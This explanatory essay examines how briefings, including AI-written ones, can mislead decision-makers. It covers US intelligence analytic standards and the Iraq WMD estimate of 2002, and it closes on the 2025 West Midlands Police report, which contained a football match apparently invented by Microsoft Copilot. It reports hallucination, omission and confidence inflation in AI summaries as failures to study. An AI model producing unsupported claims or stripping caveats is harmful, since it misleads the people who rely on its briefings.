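# AI-written briefings and the beliefs of the people who rely on them

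## The standards intelligence agencies set for a briefing

A briefing is a short document that gives a decision-maker the substance of a larger body of material. Intelligence analysts write them for presidents, and staff officers write them for commanders. Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, have begun to do part of this writing. By 2023 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built a ChatGPT-style tool to give its analysts better access to public information, as McMahon reports in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024).

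A summary written by a person or a model can leave its reader with a false belief, or with a belief held more firmly than the evidence allows. US intelligence agencies have had written standards meant to prevent this since 2007, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). ODNI replaced it with a new version in 2015.

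Decision-makers depend on summaries because they cannot observe most of what they decide about. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person. The volume of information is another obstacle. In 2023 the US agency that handles satellite imagery was taking in 70,000 new data points per second, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication.

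The same dependence makes a summary's mistakes hard to notice. Readers can't tell that a summary has left out a doubt unless they know it was in the source, and if they knew that, they would hardly have needed the summary. The style is little help, because removing qualifications usually makes a text shorter and easier to read. Readers do catch claims that conflict with what they already know, but this helps them most on familiar subjects, where they least need a briefing.

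A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A system that uses one to write a briefing typically works in two steps. First, it searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to the request. Then it puts those passages into the model's input, along with instructions, and the model generates the summary. Both steps can introduce errors. The collection may lack the key document, or the search may miss it because its wording differs from the request, and then nothing in the model's input shows that it is missing. The search may also return an outdated report, or a passage cut off just before its caveat. When generating the summary, the model can merge two reports, credit a statement to the wrong document, drop a "possibly", or fill a gap with something plausible that none of the passages contains. Human analysts make all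 of these mistakes too, but they can usually say afterwards which documents they read, whereas checking what a model was given requires a record of what the search returned.

### The five analytic standards

Congress ordered standards of this kind in a 2004 law, after the September 11 attacks and the failed intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out five, which apply to every analytic product in the US intelligence community:

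- Analysis must be objective. Analysts have to be aware of their own assumptions, use techniques that expose bias, and consider contrary information.
- It must be independent of political consideration, so that no preference for a policy shapes a judgment.
- It must be timely enough for its readers to act on.
- It must draw on all available sources of intelligence, and analysts should identify and address critical gaps.
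- It must meet nine "analytic tradecraft standards", which hold most of the practical detail.

ODNI wrote the nine tradecraft standards for human analysts, but a reader can apply most of them to a document without knowing who or what produced it, so they are also useful for evaluating AI summaries. They are a rough measure, because a document can meet most of them to varying degrees and two human graders can score the same product differently.

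### Sources

The first tradecraft standard requires source characterization, which means stating where information came from and what affects its quality and credibility. Analysts have to describe factors such as the age of the information, how the source had access to it, the source's motives and possible bias, and the chance of deliberate deception.

Under ODNI's companion directive ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source, and the note should point to the most original version of the information. They also write source descriptors, which briefly explain what makes a single source more or less credible. ODNI strongly encourages a source summary statement covering the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which ones matter most to the key judgments, and where they support or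 contradict one another.

An AI summary with a footnote on every sentence supplies only the endnotes. These help a reader find the documents, but they don't show whether three of the documents repeat a single rumor, or whether the person who started it had a grudge. A reader who takes many footnotes as a sign of quality may trust the summary too much.

Sourcing can also be missing for legitimate reasons. In a crisis, an agency may send out a product without full sourcing, but it must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. Agencies remove all sourcing information from versions for public release, so the public gets the least help in judging the evidence.

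### Uncertainty

Under the second tradecraft standard, analysts must say how uncertain their major judgments are and explain why, for instance because the information is old or sparse or the question is inherently hard. They should also name the developments that would make them more or less sure. When they state a probability, they must use estimative language, a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a percentage range.

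| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of its two sets of likelihood terms in a product. If they mix the two, they must include a note explaining that the corresponding terms mean the same thing. The probability ranges for the terms vary in width from four percentage points at the extremes to 25 for "unlikely" and "likely", and none reaches 0 or 100 percent.

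In practice, analysts may not follow the table closely. A former analyst, in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which "a tiny percentage" used the scale. The analyst proposes four bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points. That objection overstates the precision the scale demands, since its middle bands are wide. The scale's rare use is more troubling, if other analysts' experience is similar. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent only if the writer had the table in mind, and a model summarizing the text cannot tell whether the writer did.

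### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event or development is. Analytic confidence is how strong the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin can put the chance of heads at 50 percent with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50 percent chance of winning, but with hardly any confidence, and a single newspaper article could change that estimate a lot. A decision-maker should therefore rely less on the boxing estimate, and it may be worth waiting for more information before acting on it.

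ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The stated reason is to avoid confusion. Both sound like degrees of certainty, so readers tend to blend them when they appear together. If an analyst writes "We have low confidence that an attack is likely," a reader could conclude that an attack is probably not coming, when the analyst may have meant that an attack is probably coming but the evidence for this is thin.

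The rule grew out of complaints from senior readers. A paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, traces its history using research up to April 2019. ODNI (2024) released the paper under freedom of information law. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that called for separate statements of probability and confidence in the most senior products, and ODNI carried the rule into the 2015 directive. In the paper's example of the correct form, which uses two imaginary countries, analysts write in one sentence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. In a second sentence, they state that they have moderate confidence in this judgment and give their reasons.

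The same paper shows the limits of the distinction with the example of an invasion that analysts judge "almost certain", but with low confidence. The authors call this pairing nonsensical. Weak evidence cannot support a probability above 95 percent, so the two scales are separate but not independent. Much the same factors affect both, which the authors see as one reason analysts and readers keep confusing them.

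The paper's main finding is that the 2007 text of ICD 203 left confidence levels undefined. Most agencies agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria for each. All put the quality of sources first. Some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The 2015 text lists possible grounds for confidence, such as the quantity and quality of sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but still gives no criteria for the three levels. According to the paper, the revision did not end the confusion, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate".

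ICD 203 gives a probability range for "likely" but has no equivalent for "moderate confidence", although the National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's joint estimates, prints its own criteria in its products. Someone checking an AI summary can see whether it kept its source's confidence level, but it is much harder to judge whether a level the model chose itself is right.

### Evidence, judgment and alternatives

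The third tradecraft standard requires analysts to distinguish underlying intelligence information from their own assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions drawn from the information and the assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information, and should explain what would follow if it proved wrong.

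McMahon, a US intelligence analyst who wrote the report during a fellowship at Harvard, shows how an AI tool could break this rule. In his example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary that says only that the suspect drove "evasively" replaces three observations with an interpretation. The suspect may have been trying to lose the team, or may have been lost or drunk. McMahon would have the tool report the observations, give the interpretation separately, and cite a source on what counter-surveillance driving looks like. A later report then establishes that someone else was driving. If the tool kept the observations and the interpretation separate, it can withdraw the interpretation and keep the observations. If other documents have already repeated "evasively" as an observation, people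 may not think to correct it.

The fourth tradecraft standard is analysis of alternatives, which means systematically weighing explanations or outcomes other than the one the analysts favor. ODNI considers it particularly important when uncertainty is high, the subject is complex, or an improbable event would have serious consequences. Analysts should discuss matters such as an alternative's assumptions and likelihood, and identify signs that would make it more or less likely. McMahon adds that an AI tool must be able to explain why the alternative was less persuasive than the main judgment.

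That last condition is the hardest to meet. A language model can produce five alternative explanations in seconds, and the article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools can now test competing hypotheses on a scale that analysts never had time for. The opportunity seems real, but a list of alternatives at the end of a summary can look like the result of such testing even when the model added it after reaching its conclusion and the list didn't affect that conclusion. A reader can tell the difference only if the summary sets out which evidence counts against each explanation.

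### The remaining tradecraft standards

The other standards require a product to be relevant to its readers and to address the implications of what it reports. It must argue clearly, put the main message up front, and acknowledge significant information on both sides of a judgment. It must also explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones and use visual material where that helps. Analysts should tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

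The eighth standard, accuracy, has two parts that apply to summaries. Analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a briefing that hedges everything also fails. The message readers receive should also be the one the analyst intended, so a briefing can be inaccurate even if every sentence in it is defensible, if readers will predictably misunderstand it.

### ICD 203 and artificial intelligence

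McMahon pointed out in 2024 that ICD 203 does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. He thought that the duty to describe "methodologies" might cover the use of an AI tool, but noted that in practice analysts do not always know that AI has already sorted or processed the data they are reading. He proposed a new paragraph that would require analysts to rely on their independent judgment when they use generative AI, and to be able to explain their reasoning and evidence.

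ODNI does not appear to have added it. As of August 2026, ODNI's public page on the standards gives approval dates of January 2015 and June 2023 and lists no revision in 2025 or 2026. The page omits a technical amendment from 2022, so it could also be missing a minor recent change, though a rewrite of the standards themselves would be harder to overlook. The amendments since 2015 mainly concern annual training and the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias.

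ODNI has instead dealt with AI in separate documents. In December 2024 it issued a standard on citing public and commercial information which, according to Federal News Network, also covers citing AI-generated reporting. The following month it signed ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which requires that the agencies' AI systems, where relevant, enable staff to meet ICD 203 and ICD 206. Staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive.

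The duty to inform has exceptions for operational needs, security and the protection of sources and methods, which could cover much intelligence work. Most of ICD 505 also does not apply to unmodified AI tools that anyone can use for free on the same terms. ICD 203 still governs an analytic product that an analyst writes with such a tool, but it does not explicitly require the analyst to tell the reader about the tool. The Cipher Brief's article welcomes ICD 505 but considers it insufficient. It argues that the tradecraft standards should also cover the data that go into a model, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing one model over another.

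### Three ways a briefing can mislead

A briefing can mislead through a false statement, an omission or inflated confidence. An invented source of four sentences is enough to show all three:

> Two truck drivers saw army tents near the Karsk border crossing on Monday. One driver said an officer had told him the unit was there for a flood exercise. Satellite images from Tuesday show about forty tents and no artillery. The unit could be preparing to close the crossing, but we have no report of an order to do so.

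Suppose a summary contains the false statement "Satellite images from Tuesday show about forty tents and several artillery pieces." A statement from an AI model that is false or has no support in its sources is usually called a hallucination. It is the easiest of the three failures to prove, because anyone with the source can point to the sentence that contradicts it.

Another summary reads: "Two truck drivers saw army tents near the Karsk crossing on Monday, and satellite images show about forty. The unit could be preparing to close the crossing." Everything in it is supported, but it leaves out the flood exercise, the absence of artillery and the lack of any order, so the reader sees one explanation and none of the evidence against it. Every summary has to omit something, and leaving out the word "Tuesday" does no harm here. An omission misleads when the missing material would have changed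 the reader's conclusion. This summary breaches ICD 203's requirements to assess alternatives and to acknowledge contrary information.

Confidence inflation is an increase in apparent certainty between the source and the summary, or between the summary and the reader. Changing one word can cause the first kind, as when a source uses "could" and the summary reads "The unit is likely preparing to close the crossing." The word "could" does not commit the writer to a particular probability, while "likely" in ICD 203 means 55 to 80 percent. The second kind occurs when, for example, an official reads "could" in the summary and tells a colleague that the army is about to close the border.

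Faithfulness, a common measure of summaries, is the degree to which a summary contains only what its sources support. The artillery sentence fails this test, and the "likely" sentence also fails if the checker is strict about degrees of certainty. The summary that leaves out the flood exercise passes, so a high faithfulness score does not rule out a misleading omission.

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false, because sources contain mistakes. The copy of ICD 203 on ODNI's website dates its 2022 amendment to January 21 of that year, but the amendment cites a memorandum from August 2022. McMahon gives the date as December 21. A faithful summary of the directive would repeat the wrong date.

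Human summarizers fail in these ways too, even when they are summarizing the standards themselves. ODNI's archived page *Objectivity* lists a duty to tell the reader about differences between agencies. The newer public page shortens the same standard and drops that duty, although the directive still includes it. Someone who learned the rules from the newer page would not know that a briefing should report disagreement between agencies. The newer page also calls the five analytic standards "tradecraft standards", which is the name of the other nine.

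Omission bias has two meanings. In psychology it is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, trace this meaning to experiments from 1990 and 1991 and test AI models for it. A model with this bias might advise letting a scheduled operation go ahead, but advise against scheduling the same operation for the same patient if nobody had already done so. In summaries, omission bias is a one-sided pattern in what they leave out. The omission in the Karsk summary is not by itself evidence of a pattern. If a model summarized a hundred such reports and repeatedly dropped the innocent explanation but included the alarming one, that would be omission bias, and an official who read only the summaries would think the border more threatening than the reports describe.

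## The Iraq weapons estimate of 2002 and its summaries

In October 2002, less than six months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Such estimates are the agencies' most authoritative joint judgments, and an agency that disagrees can add a dissent. This one concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear program, no stockpiles of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

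Two official inquiries then compared the agencies' products with the underlying reports, so the case is a useful human baseline for AI-written briefings. Staff reviewed more than 30,000 pages and interviewed over 200 people for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). President Bush appointed the second inquiry, the WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman. In March 2005 the commission told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

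Intelligence agencies collected raw reports, such as satellite images and interviews with defectors, and wrote their own papers about them. The National Intelligence Council assembled the estimate from those papers in about three weeks, though such a document usually takes months. It put a set of key judgments at the front, and a State Department analyst told the Senate committee that many readers never get past these. Two shorter documents drew on the estimate: a one-page summary for the president and a white paper released to the public on October 4.

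### Aluminum tubes

In 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. The tubes might serve as bodies for artillery rockets or as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb. In April 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. A day later the Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, judged that a conventional military use was more likely. Its analysts soon found that Iraq had long made rockets from tubes of the same alloy, diameter and length.

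The CIA's case relied partly on a factual mistake. Its analysts told readers that the dimensions of Iraq's tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge design by the engineer Gernot Zippe. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence established that only the diameter came close. The tubes' walls were 3.3 millimeters thick, compared with about 1 millimeter in Zippe's design, and the tubes were 900 millimeters long, compared with 332.

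Over the next year the CIA issued at least nine more papers on the tubes without adding to this evidence. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not object. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, saw the president six mornings a week but testified that he did not hear of the dispute until mid-September 2002. The committee concluded that until then he could have given the president only the CIA's view.

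The full estimate set out the dispute over the tubes, with long dissents from the Energy and State departments. In the key judgments, "most agencies" saw the tubes and other purchases as "compelling evidence" of a nuclear program, with a note in parentheses that the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The phrase "most agencies" was accurate but misleading, because it included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not weigh evidence from all sources. The four that do were split two to two on whether the tubes were for centrifuges.

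The white paper mentioned the disagreement over the tubes but did not name the agencies involved. It said that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts. The officials responsible said that publishing an agency's dissent might give Iraq a plausible cover story. The white paper was milder than its source in one respect, calling the purchases "of significant concern" and dropping the phrase "compelling evidence".

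### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came mostly from one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He had left the country and told a foreign intelligence service that he had worked on seven such units. He spoke English and Arabic, interpreters put his answers into a European language, and US defense officers translated the reports back into English. American analysts received more than a hundred reports this way. A CIA analyst told the committee that the translation had caused some misunderstandings.

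In December 2000 the agencies attributed the story to a single source and called it unconfirmed, though they considered the source credible. In the 2002 estimate they stated as fact that Iraq "has" transportable production facilities, and cited multiple sources. They described Curveball as "a credible source" and a defector the intelligence community had deemed credible.

The other sources added little. One was a defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, who had described laboratories for research, not production. The estimate cited him even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that some of his information was "pure fabrication". Satellite images showed buildings at the places Curveball had named, and analysts took this as corroboration, but no image showed the mobile units. A State Department analyst said that without Curveball he could honestly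 have written only that Iraq had a motive for such a program and was trying to buy components.

Readers of the estimate did not learn how little the agencies knew about Curveball. Only one American intelligence official, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, met him before the war, in May 2000. Curveball had a "terrible hangover" at the meeting, and the official worried that he might be an alcoholic. The official later heard that the foreign intelligence service was struggling to handle Curveball and was still trying to confirm that he was who he said he was.

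The official set out these doubts in an e-mail on February 4, 2003, after reading a draft of the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell was to give at the United Nations the next day. Nobody passed the doubts on to Powell, who presented Curveball's claims as an eyewitness account. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq later called Curveball a fabricator and found that CIA analysts had relied on him too heavily because his stories fitted what they already believed.

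Even someone who knew the reports well could summarize them wrongly. In December 2003 the officer responsible for collecting Curveball's reporting wrote in an assessment for the Senate committee that Curveball had never claimed his project produced biological agents. In fact, that claim was the core of Curveball's story. The officer's agency corrected the assessment a month later, and he explained that he had misread some of the reports in his haste.

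### Unmanned aircraft

The estimate made a stronger claim about drones in its key judgments than in its chapter on biological weapons. The agencies had more than twenty reports that Iraq was developing small drones, but none suggested that the drones' probable purpose was to deliver biological agents. Other reports pointed to reconnaissance, air defense training or attacks on ships. In the chapter on biological weapons, the authors acknowledged that they had "no information linking" the current drones with biological weapons. In the key judgments, however, they wrote that Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents".

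The Air Force dissented in a footnote, arguing that the drone's small size suggested it was meant for reconnaissance. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed, but they told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they had not joined the footnote because the body of the estimate never made the claim it disputed. A State Department analyst also agreed and said he had not spoken up because the process was rushed. The Air Force appeared to be alone, even though analysts in at least two other agencies shared its view. CIA analysts also believed that most Iraqi drones were for reconnaissance or target practice, but the agency explained that those uses fell outside the scope of an estimate about weapons of mass destruction.

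The estimate also stated that Iraq's effort to buy mapping software covering the United States "strongly suggests" an interest in using drones against American targets. A CIA analyst had learned that the buyer might not have understood what he was ordering, and proposed deleting "strongly". The word stayed in because the proposal reached the officer in charge only after the agency heads had approved the text.

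The white paper attributed the drone claim to "most analysts" and omitted the Air Force's explanation. It added that Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland". The classified key judgments had discussed such attacks only as a possibility under certain conditions, chiefly if the Iraqi government feared for its survival.

| Claim | Body of the estimate | Key judgments | White paper |
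|---|---|---|---|
| The tubes are for uranium enrichment | Long dissents from two departments | Short dissent naming the Energy Department | "Some" disagree, with no department named |
| The biological program is larger than before 1991, a judgment based mainly on the mobile laboratories | "We assess"; Curveball called credible | "We judge" | Stated as fact |
| A drone is probably meant for biological weapons | Claim absent | Claim made, with the Air Force's dissent | Attributed to "most analysts", with the dissent gone |

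### How the caveats disappeared

Much of the doubt was lost from the white paper because of a decision about style. The paper had begun in May 2002 as a separate project, and officials later added a declassified version of the estimate's key judgments. The officer in charge had told the drafter to avoid "we", because the paper might appear without a named author. Deleting "we judge" and "we assess" made opinions read as facts. The officer told the committee he had thought the heading "key judgments" would make clear that they were opinions. But a similar white paper from 1998 used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt through words such as "apparently" and "probably", so avoiding "we" did not require removing the caveats.

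The authors left another caveat out of the key judgments to save space, expecting people to read the body of the estimate too. The body gave even odds that Iraq's weapons program included smallpox, "although credible evidence is limited". The key judgments gave the odds without that last clause. The committee asked a State Department analyst whether someone who read only the key judgment would have been misled. "Absolutely," the analyst replied, and pointed out that the country was then debating whether to vaccinate people against smallpox.

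The public could not check the white paper against the classified estimate it was based on. According to the National Security Archive (2004), a private group that collects declassified documents, the White House released an extract from the estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion began.

Less is known about the president's one-page summary. The White House and the CIA refused to give the Senate committee a copy, and press accounts of it differ. The New York Times reported in July 2004 that the page contained few of the qualifiers and none of the dissents. But National Journal reported in March 2006 that the page mentioned the Energy and State departments' view that the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. If National Journal is right, the shortest version identified the dissenters on the tubes more clearly than the white paper did.

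### The President's Daily Brief

The president had also been reading about Iraq's weapons in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the CIA prepared each morning. The White House withheld these articles from the Senate committee but let the WMD Commission see some of them. The commission found that the articles left little room for doubt or nuance, and that their headlines left none. Frequent reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other, even when they shared a source. A reader who sees five articles about mobile laboratories may count five pieces of evidence, although Curveball was the source for all five.

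The WMD Commission judged the daily reports "if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate. The reports often did not indicate the uncertainty behind a judgment, and the commission found that some used information from a known fabricator after the warning about him had gone out. The commission told the president in a letter that his briefings had overstated the case. The White House (2005) later quoted the criticism of the daily reports in a press release to show that the president's intelligence had not been "markedly different" from what Congress received.

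### Errors of analysis and errors of summary

Most of the failure happened before the estimate was summarized. The WMD Commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq had hidden weapons, given its record of using and concealing them. But the suspicion became a presumption, and analysts began to treat contrary evidence as a sign of deception. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Even a faithful summary would have repeated these mistakes. The estimate's table of confidence levels listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "high confidence", so someone who read every page would still have been too sure.

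The Senate committee identified a failure between analysis and summary that it called "layering". Analysts had noticed a tanker truck of a type that might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. They inferred from this that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and concluded largely from that inference that Iraq had resumed producing them and had up to 500 tons. Each step added uncertainty, but the estimate did not state that its conclusion depended on earlier guesses.

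The summaries added further errors. They removed the limits on the smallpox evidence, the names of the dissenting departments and the phrases that identified statements as opinions. Most of these changes made readers more certain of something the analysts already believed. The drone claim was more serious because the key judgments stated a conclusion that the body of the estimate did not support and that several agencies' analysts rejected.

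Haste explains some of this, but analysts told the committee that more time would have improved the wording without changing their main conclusions. Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had altered the analysis.

### Whether better wording would have mattered

Some people doubt that a more careful estimate would have changed much, because they believe the president and his advisers had already made up their minds. Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer who had overseen the white paper, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2006 that intelligence played a remarkably small part in the decision to go to war. Senators, not the White House, asked for the estimate, which fits this view. So does a CIA manager's reply to the e-mail about Curveball, which said that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The manager later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence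 that he had no inside knowledge and had formed this impression from the newspapers.

The two inquiries cannot settle the question. The Senate committee left officials' use of the intelligence to a later phase of its work, and the commission had no authority to investigate it, according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

But Congress and the public were readers too. Congress voted to authorize force about a week after the white paper appeared, and the public had no other version to read. State Department analysts marked 38 items in a draft of Powell's speech as weak or unsubstantiated, and his team removed or changed 28 of them, which also shows that a senior reader could respond to doubts when he heard them. The changes improved the speech but did not stop the war, so they support only the modest claim that clear warnings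 can change what officials tell others, even when the main decision may already be settled.

### From the inquiries to the standards

In December 2004, five months after the Senate report, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. Its provisions on analysis closely match the faults found in the Iraq estimate, though the main impetus for the law came from the commission on the September 11 attacks. The law created the post of director of national intelligence and required the director to appoint someone to check how finished products handled sources, uncertainty, judgments and alternatives. In March 2005 the WMD Commission's report added to the case for reform, and in June 2007 the director's office turned the law's requirements into ICD 203.

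Few of the principles were new, but the law gave someone the job of checking whether analysts followed them. Sherman Kent, a founder of intelligence analysis, had written in 1964 that analysts should show readers what was certain knowledge and what was reasoned judgment. The CIA's school was already teaching recruits to produce "appropriately caveated" analysis.

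## The West Midlands Police report on football supporters, 2025

In October 2025, West Midlands Police, a British force, gave local officials a report it had written to support a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv at a match in Birmingham. Unlike the Iraq estimate, which was written entirely by people, the report combined human mistakes with false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. One sentence described an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place.

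Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the case at the home secretary's request. His letter of 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), gave preliminary findings based on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the main meetings. A report by members of Parliament dated 22 February, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), contains further evidence about the use of AI.

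### From the first briefing to the ban

Maccabi were due to play Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The police expected protests over the war in Gaza, and in early September they received intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves". At first, the police still planned to let the visiting fans attend. They changed their minds after reading official Dutch reports and talking to Dutch commanders about a match between Ajax and Maccabi in Amsterdam in November 2024 that had led to serious disorder.

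The police could only recommend a ban. A safety advisory group, a local body that advises on event safety, considered their recommendation and advised Birmingham City Council, which made the decision. The home secretary explained this process in Parliament (Hansard, 2026). The gold commander, who set the strategy for the police operation, and the silver commander, who planned the tactics, dealt with the group.

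| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | West Midlands officers and Dutch commanders talk by video |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the safety group orally |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale for excluding the fans |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies in a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | Officers brief the group again, and it advises giving Maccabi fans no tickets |
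| 24 October | The group meets again and receives the written report, which includes the West Ham match |
| 6 November | The match takes place without Maccabi fans |

The West Ham match cannot have influenced the group's original advice, because its members gave that advice on 16 October and were first told of the match in the report eight days later. It is less clear what the commanders believed when they chose to recommend a ban. Cooke wrote that the inaccuracies would have been in their minds by then, but he did not date the search that produced the match. Even if the commanders already believed the match had taken place, it would have added little to the case for a ban, because the sentence Cooke quotes gives only the opponent, the competition and the date, and mentions no trouble.

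The match could have affected the second decision. After the prime minister called the ban wrong, the gold commander requested another meeting, and the chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing. The chair promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and wanted information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". At about the same time, the force was told in a review requested by the chief constable that it should have let the fans attend (Elliott, *Police chiefs told ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at Aston Villa*), but the ban stayed in place.

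### The eight inaccuracies

Cooke found the silver commander's first oral briefing broadly accurate. The inaccuracies first appeared in the gold commander's letter and then, with additions, in the report. Cooke gave eight examples from the report.

| Claim in the report | What the inspector found | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Invented |
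| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and say they mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris | Misattributed |
| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The writer had merged several sources and presented the result as fact | Conflated |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city center | Exaggerated |
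| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags | Exaggerated |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver | Exaggerated |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group | Reversed |
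| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Exaggerated |

Some of these labels are uncertain. The 5,000 figure counts as misattributed only if the Dutch commanders remember their conversation correctly. Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, told the Home Affairs Committee that the figure was a "professional assumption", which would make it a guess. The figure also contradicted the force's own records, which put the number at about 2,000.

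The other errors had some basis in fact. Cooke accepted that the disorder was significant and that Maccabi fans had targeted Muslims and pro-Palestinians. He thought the police should have described the three flag incidents precisely because they were so inflammatory. The claim about the river is the most serious because it presented a victim as several attackers.

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look larger or the fans more dangerous. If carelessness alone had caused them, some would probably have understated the disorder or the danger. The inspector listed only some of the errors, so his selection could make the pattern look stronger than it was. But he also judged that the force's written communications as a whole overstated the fans' part in the disorder. The Dutch accounts collected by the Home Affairs Committee describe some initial disorder by Maccabi fans, followed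 by a violent and antisemitic response from some local people.

### Confirmation bias

Cooke attributed the slant to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favor information that fits existing beliefs. He concluded that it had affected the content of the force's assessments and how strongly officers presented them.

The way the police gathered information supports this. They spoke to Dutch officers but apparently not to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. They did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban. They relied instead on the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, whose representative had told them he did not speak for local people. They therefore had few chances to hear from anyone who might have disagreed. But they had read official Dutch reports that contradicted the claim about the river, so a lack of information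 cannot explain that error.

Confirmation bias explains how a belief gets stronger better than how it starts. The police first planned to admit the fans. Dutch officers then said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, and the West Midlands officers gave this remark great weight. The Dutch police later confirmed the remark to the Home Affairs Committee, but said it referred to the conflict between the fans and local people, not just to the fans. West Midlands Police also wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder at a 2023 match involving fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw. The committee could not establish exactly why the inaccurate account came to be accepted.

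The police may also have been defending a decision they had already made. The letter followed a request for a clearer rationale, and the report followed public criticism of the ban. The committee concluded that the evidence had been "selected partially in order to justify the ban". Defending a decision differs from confirmation bias because people can do it even when they privately doubt the decision. The two are hard to tell apart, and both may have influenced the police. Confirmation bias affected the Iraq analysts' trust in Curveball, but they were writing before the decision to invade had been announced.

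Politics is another possible cause. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism contributed to the recommendation or that political interference influenced individual officers. The committee agreed about antisemitism but could not rule out political influence on the safety group, whose members included councillors who had campaigned against the match.

Middle East Eye pointed out that the inspector's interim review included no Muslim community groups or mosque leaders, although about 30 percent of Birmingham's population is Muslim. At that stage, he still planned to interview more community representatives. The criticism weakens his account of community relations more than his list of errors, which rests mainly on Dutch evidence and the force's own records.

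### Which claims came from Copilot

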